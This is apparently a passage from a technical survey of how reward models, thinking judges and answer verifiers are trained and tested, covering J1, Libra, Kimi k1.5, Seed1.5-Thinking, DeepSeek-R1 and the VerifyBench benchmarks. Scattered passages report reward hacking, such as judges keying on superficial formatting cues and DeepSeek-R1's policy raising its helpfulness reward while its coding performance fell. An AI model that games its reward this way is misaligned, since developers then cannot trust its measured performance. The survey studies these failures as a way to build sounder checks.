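This training does not set a pass mark on the 10-point scale. The reward depends only on which response scores higher, so, as with Bradley–Terry training, a judge can rank every pair correctly without one threshold that works for all prompts. J1's reward also ignores the size of the difference, so scores of 9.0 and 8.9 get the same reward as scores of 9 and 1.

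The starting model may already treat 5 out of 10 as mediocre, and the prompt instructs it to compare the response with an ideal answer, but the reward does not depend on whether the model keeps to this scale. For the maths pairs, a rule could have rewarded the model for scoring correct responses above 5 and wrong ones below, because each response either reaches the known answer or misses it. The chat pairs could not support such a rule because their labels record only which response is better.

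### Changes to the reward

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for wrong verdicts and a reward for putting the reasoning in the requested format. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge picks the response that satisfies a list of constraints.

| Reward | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
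|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right verdict | 59.2% | 73.4% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| With a penalty for a wrong verdict | 59.1% | 70.8% | 44.9% | 42.0% |
| With a reward for format | 58.3% | 71.8% | 40.3% | 49.3% |

They concluded that the simplest reward works best, by a small margin. But under GRPO, as long as every verdict is either right or wrong, a reward of −1 for a wrong verdict gives the same advantages as a reward of 0, so the penalty should make no difference to training. The 6.3-point gap between the two rewards on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs, is therefore a rough measure of how much two runs differ by chance, and most of the other differences in the table are smaller.

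Other design choices had little effect on the PPE scores. Asking the judge to plan its evaluation first gave similar results to the default prompt, and so did asking it for two scores instead of a verdict.

### Written reasoning on correctness labels

Before reinforcement learning became common for judges, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) trained thinking judges by supervised learning, which requires examples of reasoning to imitate. The paper compared three verifiers that see a problem and a solution but no reference answer. A scalar verifier, like that of Cobbe and colleagues, outputs a number. A direct generative verifier answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". A reasoning verifier checks the solution step by step before answering, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32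 attempts.

In one grade-school math problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each with a 20% discount for buying both. One incorrect solution used $8 as the price of the bundle instead of $16, so its answer was a saving of $42 instead of $34. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the price of the bundle, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

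Zhang and colleagues measured how often each verifier's top choice among several solutions was correct. The direct generative verifier did about as well as the scalar one or slightly better, so replacing the numeric score with a word changed little. The reasoning verifier did substantially better. After training only on grade-school problems, it was as accurate when choosing among 5 solutions to harder competition problems as the scalar verifier was when choosing among 32.

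Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the examples of reasoning. Keeping only those that ended in the right verdict was not enough, because a random guess is right half the time and leaves flawed reasoning in the data. The researchers therefore gave Gemini a correct solution to compare with while it wrote, then removed that solution from the verifier's training input. Besides its format, the reasoning verifier had the advantages of explanations from another model and 32 attempts at judging each solution. Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-Thinking also compare verdicts with and without reasoning, each in its own training system.

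### A judge of single solutions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, combined the supervised and reinforcement-learning methods. DeepSeek-R1 judged maths solutions that had already been labelled correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept the judgments that agreed with the labels. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on these judgments and then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict minus a penalty for excessive length. The resulting judge decides whether a single solution is correct without seeing a reference answer.

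In one ablation on Libra Bench, the supervised stage alone gave 77.1% accuracy, reinforcement learning alone gave 68.9%, and the full procedure gave 81.7%. Libra Bench contains 3,740 solutions by five reasoning models to 204 difficult maths problems, and half the solutions are correct.

Each test item is a single solution, so scalar reward models need a threshold to turn their scores into verdicts. Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its best average accuracy on the benchmark itself, which no user could do for new problems. The best scalar model still reached only 66.6%, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4.1 and 78.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The scalar models also lacked written reasoning, so the lack of a built-in threshold is only one possible cause of their low scores.

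Wrong solutions were harder to judge than correct ones. DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied Libra's training judgments, accepted 33% of the wrong solutions and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Libra accepted 25% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11% of the correct ones, so its advantage came from accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Zhou and colleagues trained a second version that also learned from existing preference pairs. Comparing the two versions gives some of the most direct evidence on how useful correctness labels are for reward modelling.

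| Benchmark | Correctness labels only | Correctness labels and preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Libra Bench (is this solution correct?) | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| PPE correctness (which response is correct?) | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE preference (which response do people prefer?) | 63.9% | 66.5% |
| RMB (which response is better, on general prompts?) | 65.5% | 72.9% |

The judge trained only on correctness labels could choose between two responses, and it did best when the better response was the correct one. Adding preference pairs helped most on general prompts and slightly lowered accuracy on single solutions. The version trained with preference pairs also trained on ordinary answers to general questions. In a separate ablation, adding such answers raised the RewardBench score from 89.3% to 90.7%, so the preference labels may not account for all of the improvement.

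Seven judges labelled solutions to problems without using the reference answers, and policies trained on the resulting pairs did better the more accurate the judge was on Libra Bench. With Libra's labels, one 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 39.2% to 43.3% on AIME 2025.

### Whether learning to verify improves solving

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that can find mistakes in solutions also makes fewer of its own. The researchers used maths problems and three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions, with no reward for solving a problem.

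The judging copy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program labelled them by their final answers. The researchers dropped problems with no correct solution and trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks and the average length of a solution in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to verify |
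|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to verify were about as accurate as models trained to solve, and their solutions were much shorter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models trained to verify stopped making checks that changed nothing. They also asked models to continue solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes, and the models trained to verify recovered most often.

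Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its accuracy on four of the benchmarks, so it was a weak baseline for training to verify. On average, the model's most common answer was correct 23.1% of the time before any training, 23.4% after training to solve and 25.1% after training to verify. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the copy trained to verify did better than the copy trained to solve on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

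Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve does not improve verification. When the models judged another model's solutions, this was true only of the two smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 45.6% to 46.0% by learning to solve, but reached 62.3% by learning to verify. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, improved from 64.5% to 68.8% by learning to solve, almost as much as by learning to verify (69.5%).

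Supervised experiments suggest that training a model to solve problems helps it verify solutions, and vice versa. In *Generative Verifiers*, adding correct solutions to the training data improved verification on every task, although adding too many made it worse. Adding verification examples also improved solving. Chen and colleagues got their best results at two of the three model sizes by alternating training between the two tasks, which raised the largest model's average accuracy to 40.3%. Alternating requires extra computation, and they did not test models above 7 billion parameters.

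### Verifiers that use several rounds and tools

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents to check a solution. One works forwards from the problem, testing whether each step follows from the last, and the other works backwards from the answer, testing whether it satisfies the problem's conditions. Both plan their checks, carry them out over several rounds and can run Python code. The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model to act as both agents, first on 15,000 generated examples and then by GRPO on 50,000 more, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

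They tested how often each scorer's choice among 128 solutions was correct. Gaokao2023 contains questions from China's university entrance examination.

| Scorer | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a scalar reward model | 53.8% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning but without this training | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL verifier, from Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

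Zhang and colleagues emphasise their verifier's 25.2-point lead over the Skywork model on MATH500. Qwen3-4B already led by 18.6 points before they trained it, so the remaining 6.6 points are a better estimate of what the new method added. The gain over Qwen3-4B is larger on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, and the gain amounts to five of them.

The method also uses more computation. Its judgments averaged 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation rather than from the two agents, because repeated judgments also improve ordinary thinking judges. In ablations, each agent alone was competitive with the full system, and the verifier clearly outperformed the base model even without Python.

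### Rewards for lucky guesses

When a verdict has only two options, a guess has an even chance of earning a reward, which limits how much a verifier can learn about reasoning from the reward. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to verifiers that decide whether an image matches its description, arguing that such a verifier can earn high rewards by guessing or relying on superficial patterns.

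Superficial patterns are a more serious problem than random guesses. Random guesses match the label only some of the time, so training does not consistently favour them. Relying on a cue that correlates with the label, such as careless formatting in wrong solutions, earns more reward on average than guessing, so training reinforces it. A judge could then write convincing reasoning while basing its verdict on the formatting.

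The proposed remedy is to check part of the explanation as well. When an image is wrong, the verifier must draw a box around the error, and the reward depends on how much its box overlaps the true one. A program can calculate the overlap, so training doesn't need a second model to grade the explanation. The verifier is also much less likely to locate an error by luck than to guess a yes-or-no answer correctly.

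Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using the boxes. In joint training, a box earned a reward only if the verdict was also right. In separate training, giving verdicts and producing boxes were different tasks, each with its own reward. The scores are from ViVerBench, a test of judgments about images.

| Starting model | Before training | Joint rewards | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
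| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Rewarding written explanations graded by another model gave almost the same results as joint training with boxes. The gains are small, and the comparison lacks versions of the models that had the same additional training but were rewarded only for verdicts, so it does not show how much the boxes contributed or how much guessing they prevented. A maths verifier could use a similar check if the training data marked the first wrong step in each solution, but labels based only on final answers do not identify that step.

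### Separating the question from the format

These experiments often change several things at once. The table lists four comparisons and what differs in each besides the scorer's accuracy.

| Comparison | Same training objective? | Same form of output? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and scalar verifiers in *Generative Verifiers* | Yes | No | Gemini's explanations and 32 attempts |
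| J1-70B and DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Partly | No | Starting model and training pairs |
| The two versions of Libra | Partly | Yes | Answers to general questions |
| AgentV-RL and Skywork-V2 | No | No | Starting model and tools |

The evidence that reasoning helps judges assess correctness is fairly strong, because several teams found this with different models and data. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, also report that a judge trained to reason with a rule-based reward outperformed classifiers trained for the same task. The evidence that correctness training carries over poorly to human preferences is weaker. J1 and Libra suggest this, but neither project trained matched judges on correctness and preference labels for the same responses.

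Such an experiment would be straightforward for maths. Researchers could take one set of solutions, label each as correct or incorrect, and ask people which solution in each pair they prefer. They could then train two copies of the same thinking judge, one on each set of labels, and test both copies on single solutions and on pairs.

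## What developers report about their own training systems

Companies that train large models rarely publish matched experiments of this kind, but their technical reports record which rewards they used for which prompts, in training runs that few academic researchers could afford. Most reports describe only the final system, so they are better evidence of what developers do than of how much each choice contributes to performance.

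### Two correctness checkers for Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains one of the few direct comparisons. The company's developers rewarded the policy for correctness, using tests to check code. For maths problems with free-form answers, they trained two verifier models to decide whether an answer matched the reference, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2).

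| | Scalar checker | Reasoning checker |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Question, reference answer and response | Question, reference answer and response |
| Output | One number | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| Training examples | About 800,000 | About 800,000 |
| Accuracy in spot checks | 84.4% | 98.5% |

Both models judged correctness from the same three inputs, so neither the task nor access to the reference can explain the 14-point gap. The most obvious remaining difference is the form of the output. Showing that two expressions are equal can take several steps of algebra, and the scalar checker had to produce its number without writing out any of those steps.

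The training data differed too. The reasoning checker learned from examples with written reasoning, and the developers do not explain where that reasoning came from. They modelled the scalar checker on InstructGPT's reward model but do not name its loss. If they used the Bradley–Terry loss, as InstructGPT did, the checker would have had no common threshold for accepting answers, which could explain part of the gap.

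The developers also don't report how many responses they checked or how they chose them. The choice matters more than the number. If they had checked only 100 random responses with each model, the gap would still be 3.7 times its standard error. But a sample full of unusual answer forms would make the scalar checker look worse than it is on ordinary responses.

If the two accuracy figures held during training, the policy would receive far fewer wrong rewards from the reasoning checker than from the scalar one. If errors are also independent and the policy generates eight responses to each problem, at least one response would get the wrong reward on 74% of problems with the scalar checker and 11% with the reasoning checker. Moonshot used the reasoning checker for reinforcement learning but reports no matching run with the scalar checker, so the effect of the choice of checker on the policy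 is unknown.

Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer would reward a lucky guess, so the developers removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For general question answering, they also had a model guess answers without reasoning and dropped any question the model got right within eight attempts.

Coding problems needed filtering as well, because many had no public tests. Kimi k1.5 generated 50 tests for each problem, and the developers ran ten accepted solutions on them. They kept a test if at least seven solutions gave the same result, and kept the problem if at least nine solutions passed all the remaining tests. They added 323 of 1,000 contest problems to the training set.

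### Two verifiers and a reward model in Seed1.5-Thinking

ByteDance's report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) covers both objectives. The developers split their training prompts into "verifiable" and "non-verifiable". The verifiable prompts included 100,000 science and maths problems, about 10,000 logic puzzles, and programming problems with tests. The non-verifiable prompts included creative writing, translation, role-playing and general-knowledge questions. Many knowledge questions have correct answers, so the split partly reflects which prompts had a usable way to check the response.

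ByteDance built two verifiers for problems with reference answers. Both take the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. Seed-Verifier follows principles written by people and outputs YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before judging. ByteDance trained it alongside maths problems, treating judging as another task with a checkable answer.

| | Seed-Verifier | Seed-Thinking-Verifier |
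|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training examples | Over 98% | Over 99% |
| Accuracy on 456 hand-labelled examples | 82.7% | 99.3% |

Seed-Verifier made 79 mistakes on the hand-labelled examples, and the other verifier made 3. But the developers chose those examples from cases that Seed-Verifier judged inconsistently. For example, given the reference 2¹⁹ and the answer 524288, it might output YES on one attempt and NO on the next. The test therefore exaggerates the difference on ordinary responses. If such cases made up 5% of all responses and the two verifiers did equally well on the rest, the overall gap in accuracy would be 0.8 percentage points instead of 16.6.

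A small overall gap could still matter, because a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that its verifier accepts. ByteDance reports that written reasoning made this exploitation harder, but gives no measurements. The reasoning also used much more computing time. As with Kimi k1.5, both verifiers receive the same question and reference answer, but they also differ in training, and the report barely describes how Seed-Verifier was trained.

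The developers also checked the reference answers. They had strong reasoning models answer each question several times. If the models agreed with one another but not with the reference, the developers treated the reference as suspect and sent it to human experts.

For non-verifiable prompts, ByteDance trained a reward model on human preferences collected for an earlier model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, mainly for tasks such as creative writing and summarisation. The reward model compares two responses, and its probability of answering "YES" or "NO" is the reward.

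### Keeping two kinds of reward on one scale

ByteDance found that this pairwise reward model made training more stable than a conventional one, particularly when verifiable and non-verifiable prompts were mixed. The developers suggest that it produced fewer extreme scores, so its rewards stayed closer to the verifier's.

This explanation is plausible because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range and can be far below zero, as they were in HelpSteer2-Preference. Suppose a policy trains with a critic, as in PPO, and the critic predicts a reward of 1 for both a maths answer and an essay. If the maths answer fails its check and gets 0, its reward is 1 lower than predicted. If the reward model gives the essay −15, its reward is 16 lower than predicted, so before any rescaling the essay affects the update as much as 16 failed maths answers. When every reward is a probability or a yes-or-no verdict,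 a reward can't differ by more than 1 from a prediction between 0 and 1.

GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, which prevents one prompt from outweighing another in this way. An extreme score can still distort the advantages in its own group. If four essays score 2, 1, 0 and −30, their advantages are 0.65, 0.58, 0.50 and −1.73, so training barely distinguishes between the first three.

Passing an ordinary reward score through the sigmoid would also keep it between 0 and 1, but the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores could push them all towards 0 or all towards 1. Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids this.

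Even on a shared scale, the two rewards mean different things. A probability of 0.5 from the reward model means two responses are about equally good, and both may be wrong. ByteDance presents its explanation as a possibility and gives no figures for the improvement in stability. Its reward model also differed from a conventional one in both input and output, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

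### Rules and trained models in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used only rules, not trained verifiers, to reward reasoning during reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they had seen policies exploit trained reward models in long runs, and that retraining those models would have taken a lot of computation. For general prompts, where no rule was available, they trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score safety.

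| Prompts in reinforcement learning | Source of the main reward | Data used to train the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 maths, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic problems | Automatic answer checks | None |
| 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests | None |
| 66,000 general questions | Helpfulness model | 66,000 preference pairs |
| 12,000 safety questions | Safety model | Responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe |

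DeepSeek-V3, a language model, produced the preference labels. It judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the researchers averaged the results. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. They instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first and to correct mistakes in both responses before considering relevance and concision. The labels therefore partly reflect correctness, as far as DeepSeek-V3 could judge it, but none of the prompts were reasoning problems.

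Guo and colleagues trained the safety model on labels for single responses, as one would train a verifier, but the labels recorded whether each response was safe rather than correct. The main paper contrasts this method with the pairwise loss used for the helpfulness model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes both models as trained on ranked responses. The main paper is more specific about the labels and the loss, so its account is probably correct.

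The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the policy's reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well, because harmful content could appear there.

DeepSeek used a thinking judge as a verifier outside reinforcement learning, when it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised training. Where rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 received the question, the reference answer and the response, then wrote an analysis and a verdict. DeepSeek kept only the responses judged correct. The judge is harder to exploit here than in reinforcement learning, because it filters a fixed set of responses and the policy does not keep adapting to its mistakes.

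The researchers also limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with these rewards led the policy to exploit them. In one run described in the supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming problems fell.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage of training. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard are chat benchmarks on which a language model judges the responses.

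| Stage completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervised training | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| Second supervised training | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Training on reasoning problems raised the AIME score by 15 points and had mixed effects on the chat benchmarks. The last stage raised the chat scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points but the AIME score by only 1.7. These results are consistent with each kind of reward mainly improving what it measures.

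However, the last stage differed in more than its rewards, since it also added general prompts and started from a model with less room to improve at maths. The Arena Hard gain is also hard to interpret, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena Hard's prompt format. The policy may have learned to produce answers that score well under that format, as well as answers that people prefer.

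### Reports from 2026

Developers reporting in 2026 still separate prompts with checkable answers from those without. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun describes a separate reward system for each. Rules check logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers check science and maths. A reward model trained on preference pairs scores responses to prompts without checkable answers.

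StepFun also measured how the choice of verifier affected the policy, which Moonshot and ByteDance did not report. In a 450-step training test on an internal model, model-based verifiers for science and maths gave results 2.0% better on average than Math-Verify. ByteDance notes in *Seed1.5-Thinking* that two reinforcement-learning runs of a reasoning model can differ by as much as 10 points, so a comparison of single runs could easily show a gain this small by chance.

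StepFun's reward model is a thinking judge that compares each response with a fixed baseline response to the same prompt and estimates the probability that the new response is better. The shared baseline makes scores for the same prompt comparable. But a 70% chance of winning means more against a strong baseline than a weak one, so no single probability works as a pass mark across prompts.

The developers trained this judge on preference pairs with the same kind of loss as a scalar reward model. To discourage lucky guesses, they added a second model, MetaRM, which lowers the training reward when the judge picks the right response for a bad reason. In a 200-step test, adding MetaRM improved results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. The method relies on MetaRM to detect bad reasoning.

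On open-ended prompts, StepFun rewards responses according to whether they are preferred to a baseline. To help keep them accurate, it gives a reward of zero to any response that contains invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. A separate judge grades research reports, marking each item on a list of criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three marks into two reward values.

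*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also uses yes-or-no rewards for reasoning problems, with judge models or test systems that vary by subject. For general prompts, it combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Z.ai says outcome reward models score more consistently than generative ones but are easier to exploit. It does not report measurements of this trade-off.

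Correctness is also a goal of GLM-5's general training. Its developers list factual errors, faulty logic and misunderstood instructions as problems to fix before improving tone or style, since a polished response with a factual error can mislead the user. In practice, developers divide prompts by whether a reliable check exists. Factual accuracy matters for both groups, but on general prompts the reward has to cover other qualities too.

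Both developers also handle responses that fail for reasons unrelated to their quality, much as Liu and colleagues did with their "invalid" label. If a response reaches the length limit, StepFun replaces the usual reward of zero with the critic's estimate of how the response would have turned out. Training stayed stable even when 20% of responses were cut off. Z.ai discards a coding agent's attempt if it failed because the test environment crashed.

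The range of tasks with automatic checks has grown. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLVR on 37 datasets in 21 training environments, including formal proofs, long documents, conversations with tool use, and software engineering. Two environments are for safety. One discourages unnecessary refusals, and the other makes the model harder to manipulate into unsafe responses. A year earlier, DeepSeek had used a trained reward model for safety.

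Some developers now use written criteria, called rubrics, instead of a preference model. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with a rubric-based reward in which the model evaluates its own responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, gives rubric scores nine times the weight of rule-based checks.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) uses information stored with each task to decide whether to score it with rules, a rubric or both. The rules compare an agent's answer with a reference, and a language model takes over if the rule-based check fails to run. Rubrics cover criteria that are hard to match directly, such as how well the agent did on a long task. The developers convert both results to 0 or 1, so a reward of 1 can mean either that an answer matched the reference or that the agent's work was judged satisfactory.

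## Tests on fixed sets of responses

Developers' accuracy figures are hard to compare because each company tested its scorers on its own sample of responses. Researchers can compare scorers more directly by running them all on one public set of labelled responses, which requires no training run. The results still depend heavily on how the researchers chose the responses and what each scorer has to decide.

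### Ranking accuracy and verification accuracy

A reward-model benchmark gives the scorer two or more responses to the same prompt and measures how often the best one gets the highest score. A verifier benchmark gives it single responses and measures how often its verdict matches the correctness label. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, contrast the two measures, which in slightly different notation are:

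Ranking accuracy = share of pairs in which *R*(*x*, *y*⁺) > *R*(*x*, *y*⁻)

Verification accuracy = share of responses for which *V*(*R*(*x*, *a*, *y*)) = *z*

Here *a* is the reference answer, *z* is the correctness label, and *V* is a rule, such as a threshold, that turns a score into a verdict.

A model can have perfect ranking accuracy and poor verification accuracy, as with the two maths problems that had no common threshold. The gap widens with more problems, such as these four:

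| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Problem 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Problem 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Problem 4 | 0 | −2 |

The correct response scores higher in every pair, so the ranking accuracy is 100%. But no threshold gives more than five right verdicts out of eight. A threshold of 5, for example, accepts the wrong response to problem 1 and rejects the correct responses to problems 3 and 4. If the pattern continued over 100 problems, the best threshold would give the right verdict 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

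A perfect verifier can also fail a ranking test, because it can only guess which of two correct responses a rater preferred.

### VerifyBench and its hard subset

Yan and colleagues took reasoning questions with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them. At least two people judged each selected response, and another annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. The answers are split equally among numbers, formulas, multiple-choice options and other text.

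For the hard subset, VerifyBench-Hard, 18 models wrote about 1.45 million responses. Five language models judged them, and Yan and colleagues selected from the responses that split the judges three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 responses remained, 291 correct and 709 wrong. They attribute the imbalance to large models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

Every verifier in the table below received the reference answer. The top row gives the score of a program that rejects everything.

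| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did well on the standard set but barely beat the always-reject program on the hard one. Math-Verify scored higher on the hard set than on the standard one, probably because its most common error is rejecting correct responses, and most of the hard responses are wrong.

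The selection method makes the hard set difficult for the five judges used to build it, which include Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. When five judges split three to two, two or three are right, so their average accuracy must fall between 40% and 60%, however good they are. The same five models averaged 60.6% when Yan and colleagues tested them on the finished set. GPT-4o, CompassVerifier and gpt-oss-120b took no part in the selection, so their scores are fairer measures of ability.

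GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values. Judges often rejected a correct set of values because the response listed them in a different order from the reference. They also rejected correct but unsimplified formulas.

### Removing the reference answer

Yan and colleagues repeated the standard test with the same judges but without the reference answers. The judges still had to decide whether each response was correct, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the reference answers.

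| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Qwen3-32B made five times as many errors without the reference. Qwen3-1.7B with the reference slightly outscored the much larger Qwen3-235B without it. Llama-3.2-1B did no worse without the reference, but it was already scoring below chance with it.

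Reward models do not take a reference answer, so Yan and colleagues tested them by pairing the two responses to each VerifyBench question and counting how often the correct one scored higher. Four general-purpose reward models that scored between 88.5% and 93.3% on RewardBench scored only 62.4% to 69.6% on these pairs. Two specialised reward models did worse on RewardBench, at 82.1% and 75.5%, but better on the VerifyBench pairs, at 78.0% and 75.9%. A high score on a general reward-model benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise correct answers.

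Choosing between two responses is usually easier than judging one alone. Even so, the best reward model was no more accurate on pairs than Qwen3-32B was on single responses without a reference.

### Strict and lenient verifiers

A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology, all with reference answers. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote one response to each question, averaging 4,553 tokens, and experts judged 45% of the responses correct.

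The researchers varied how much of the response a verifier received and how much the verifier could write. The table shows results for verifiers that received the full response. Recall is the share of correct responses that a verifier accepts.

| Verifier | Output limit | Maths accuracy | Maths recall | Overall accuracy | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 8 tokens | 81.6% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 85.5% |
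| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 tokens | 78.2% | 92.0% | 83.5% | 93.7% |
| xVerify-8B | About 4,000 tokens | 81.6% | 55.8% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 4,000 tokens | 77.9% | 47.5% | 82.4% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | About 4,000 tokens | 85.4% | 80.1% | 91.1% | 93.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers such as xVerify are accurate but miss valid answers written in unexpected ways. All four xVerify models missed at least a third of the correct maths answers. General-purpose models accepted a wider range of answers, but their behaviour changed more with the test conditions.

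With the longer output limit, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's maths recall fell from 92.0% to 47.5%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It missed many more correct answers but made about as many errors in total, so it must have accepted far fewer wrong answers. A developer looking only at accuracy would not notice that the verifier had gone from lenient to strict.

Qwen3-14B shows that a general-purpose model can combine high accuracy with high recall. It needed enough tokens to reason, and gave no valid verdicts with an 8-token limit. All the models used a prompt written for xVerify, which may have disadvantaged the general-purpose ones.

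Li and colleagues recommend using a general-purpose model as a first filter and a specialised verifier for the final decision. This would reduce wrong acceptances, but it would still miss every correct answer that the specialised verifier rejects.

The smallest xVerify model's accuracy again varied with the choice of responses. It scored about 89% on this benchmark, 82.5% on Yan and colleagues' standard set and 78.1% on VerifyBench-Hard.

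### One reward model at four thresholds

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried four thresholds for turning scores from AceMath-7B-RM, Nvidia's reward model for maths, into verdicts. They used 250 problems on which correctness is hard to check. Half have complicated answer formats that often cause checkers to reject correct answers, and the other half are problems that Llama-3.1-8B almost never gets right. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses.

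Tao and colleagues compared the reward model with three rule-based checkers and with general-verifier, a language model trained to check answers against references. Two of the rule-based checkers come from verl, a library for reinforcement learning.

| Scorer | Sees the reference? | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | Yes | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
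| math_verify (verl) | Yes | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Math-Verify library | Yes | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| general-verifier | Yes | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | No | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | No | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | No | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | No | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 7 barely changed the accuracy of the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, because it accepted fewer wrong responses but also rejected more correct ones. The share of wrong responses it accepted fell from nearly half to 18.1%, but at the higher threshold it accepted only 62.4% of the correct ones. The best rule-based checker accepted more than 62.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones.

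The comparison is uneven because only the rules use the reference answer. The best checker beat the reward model at its best threshold by 8 points, and removing the reference from the larger judges of Yan and colleagues lowered their scores by at least that much. The results therefore do not show that rules would be better than reward models if both had the same information.

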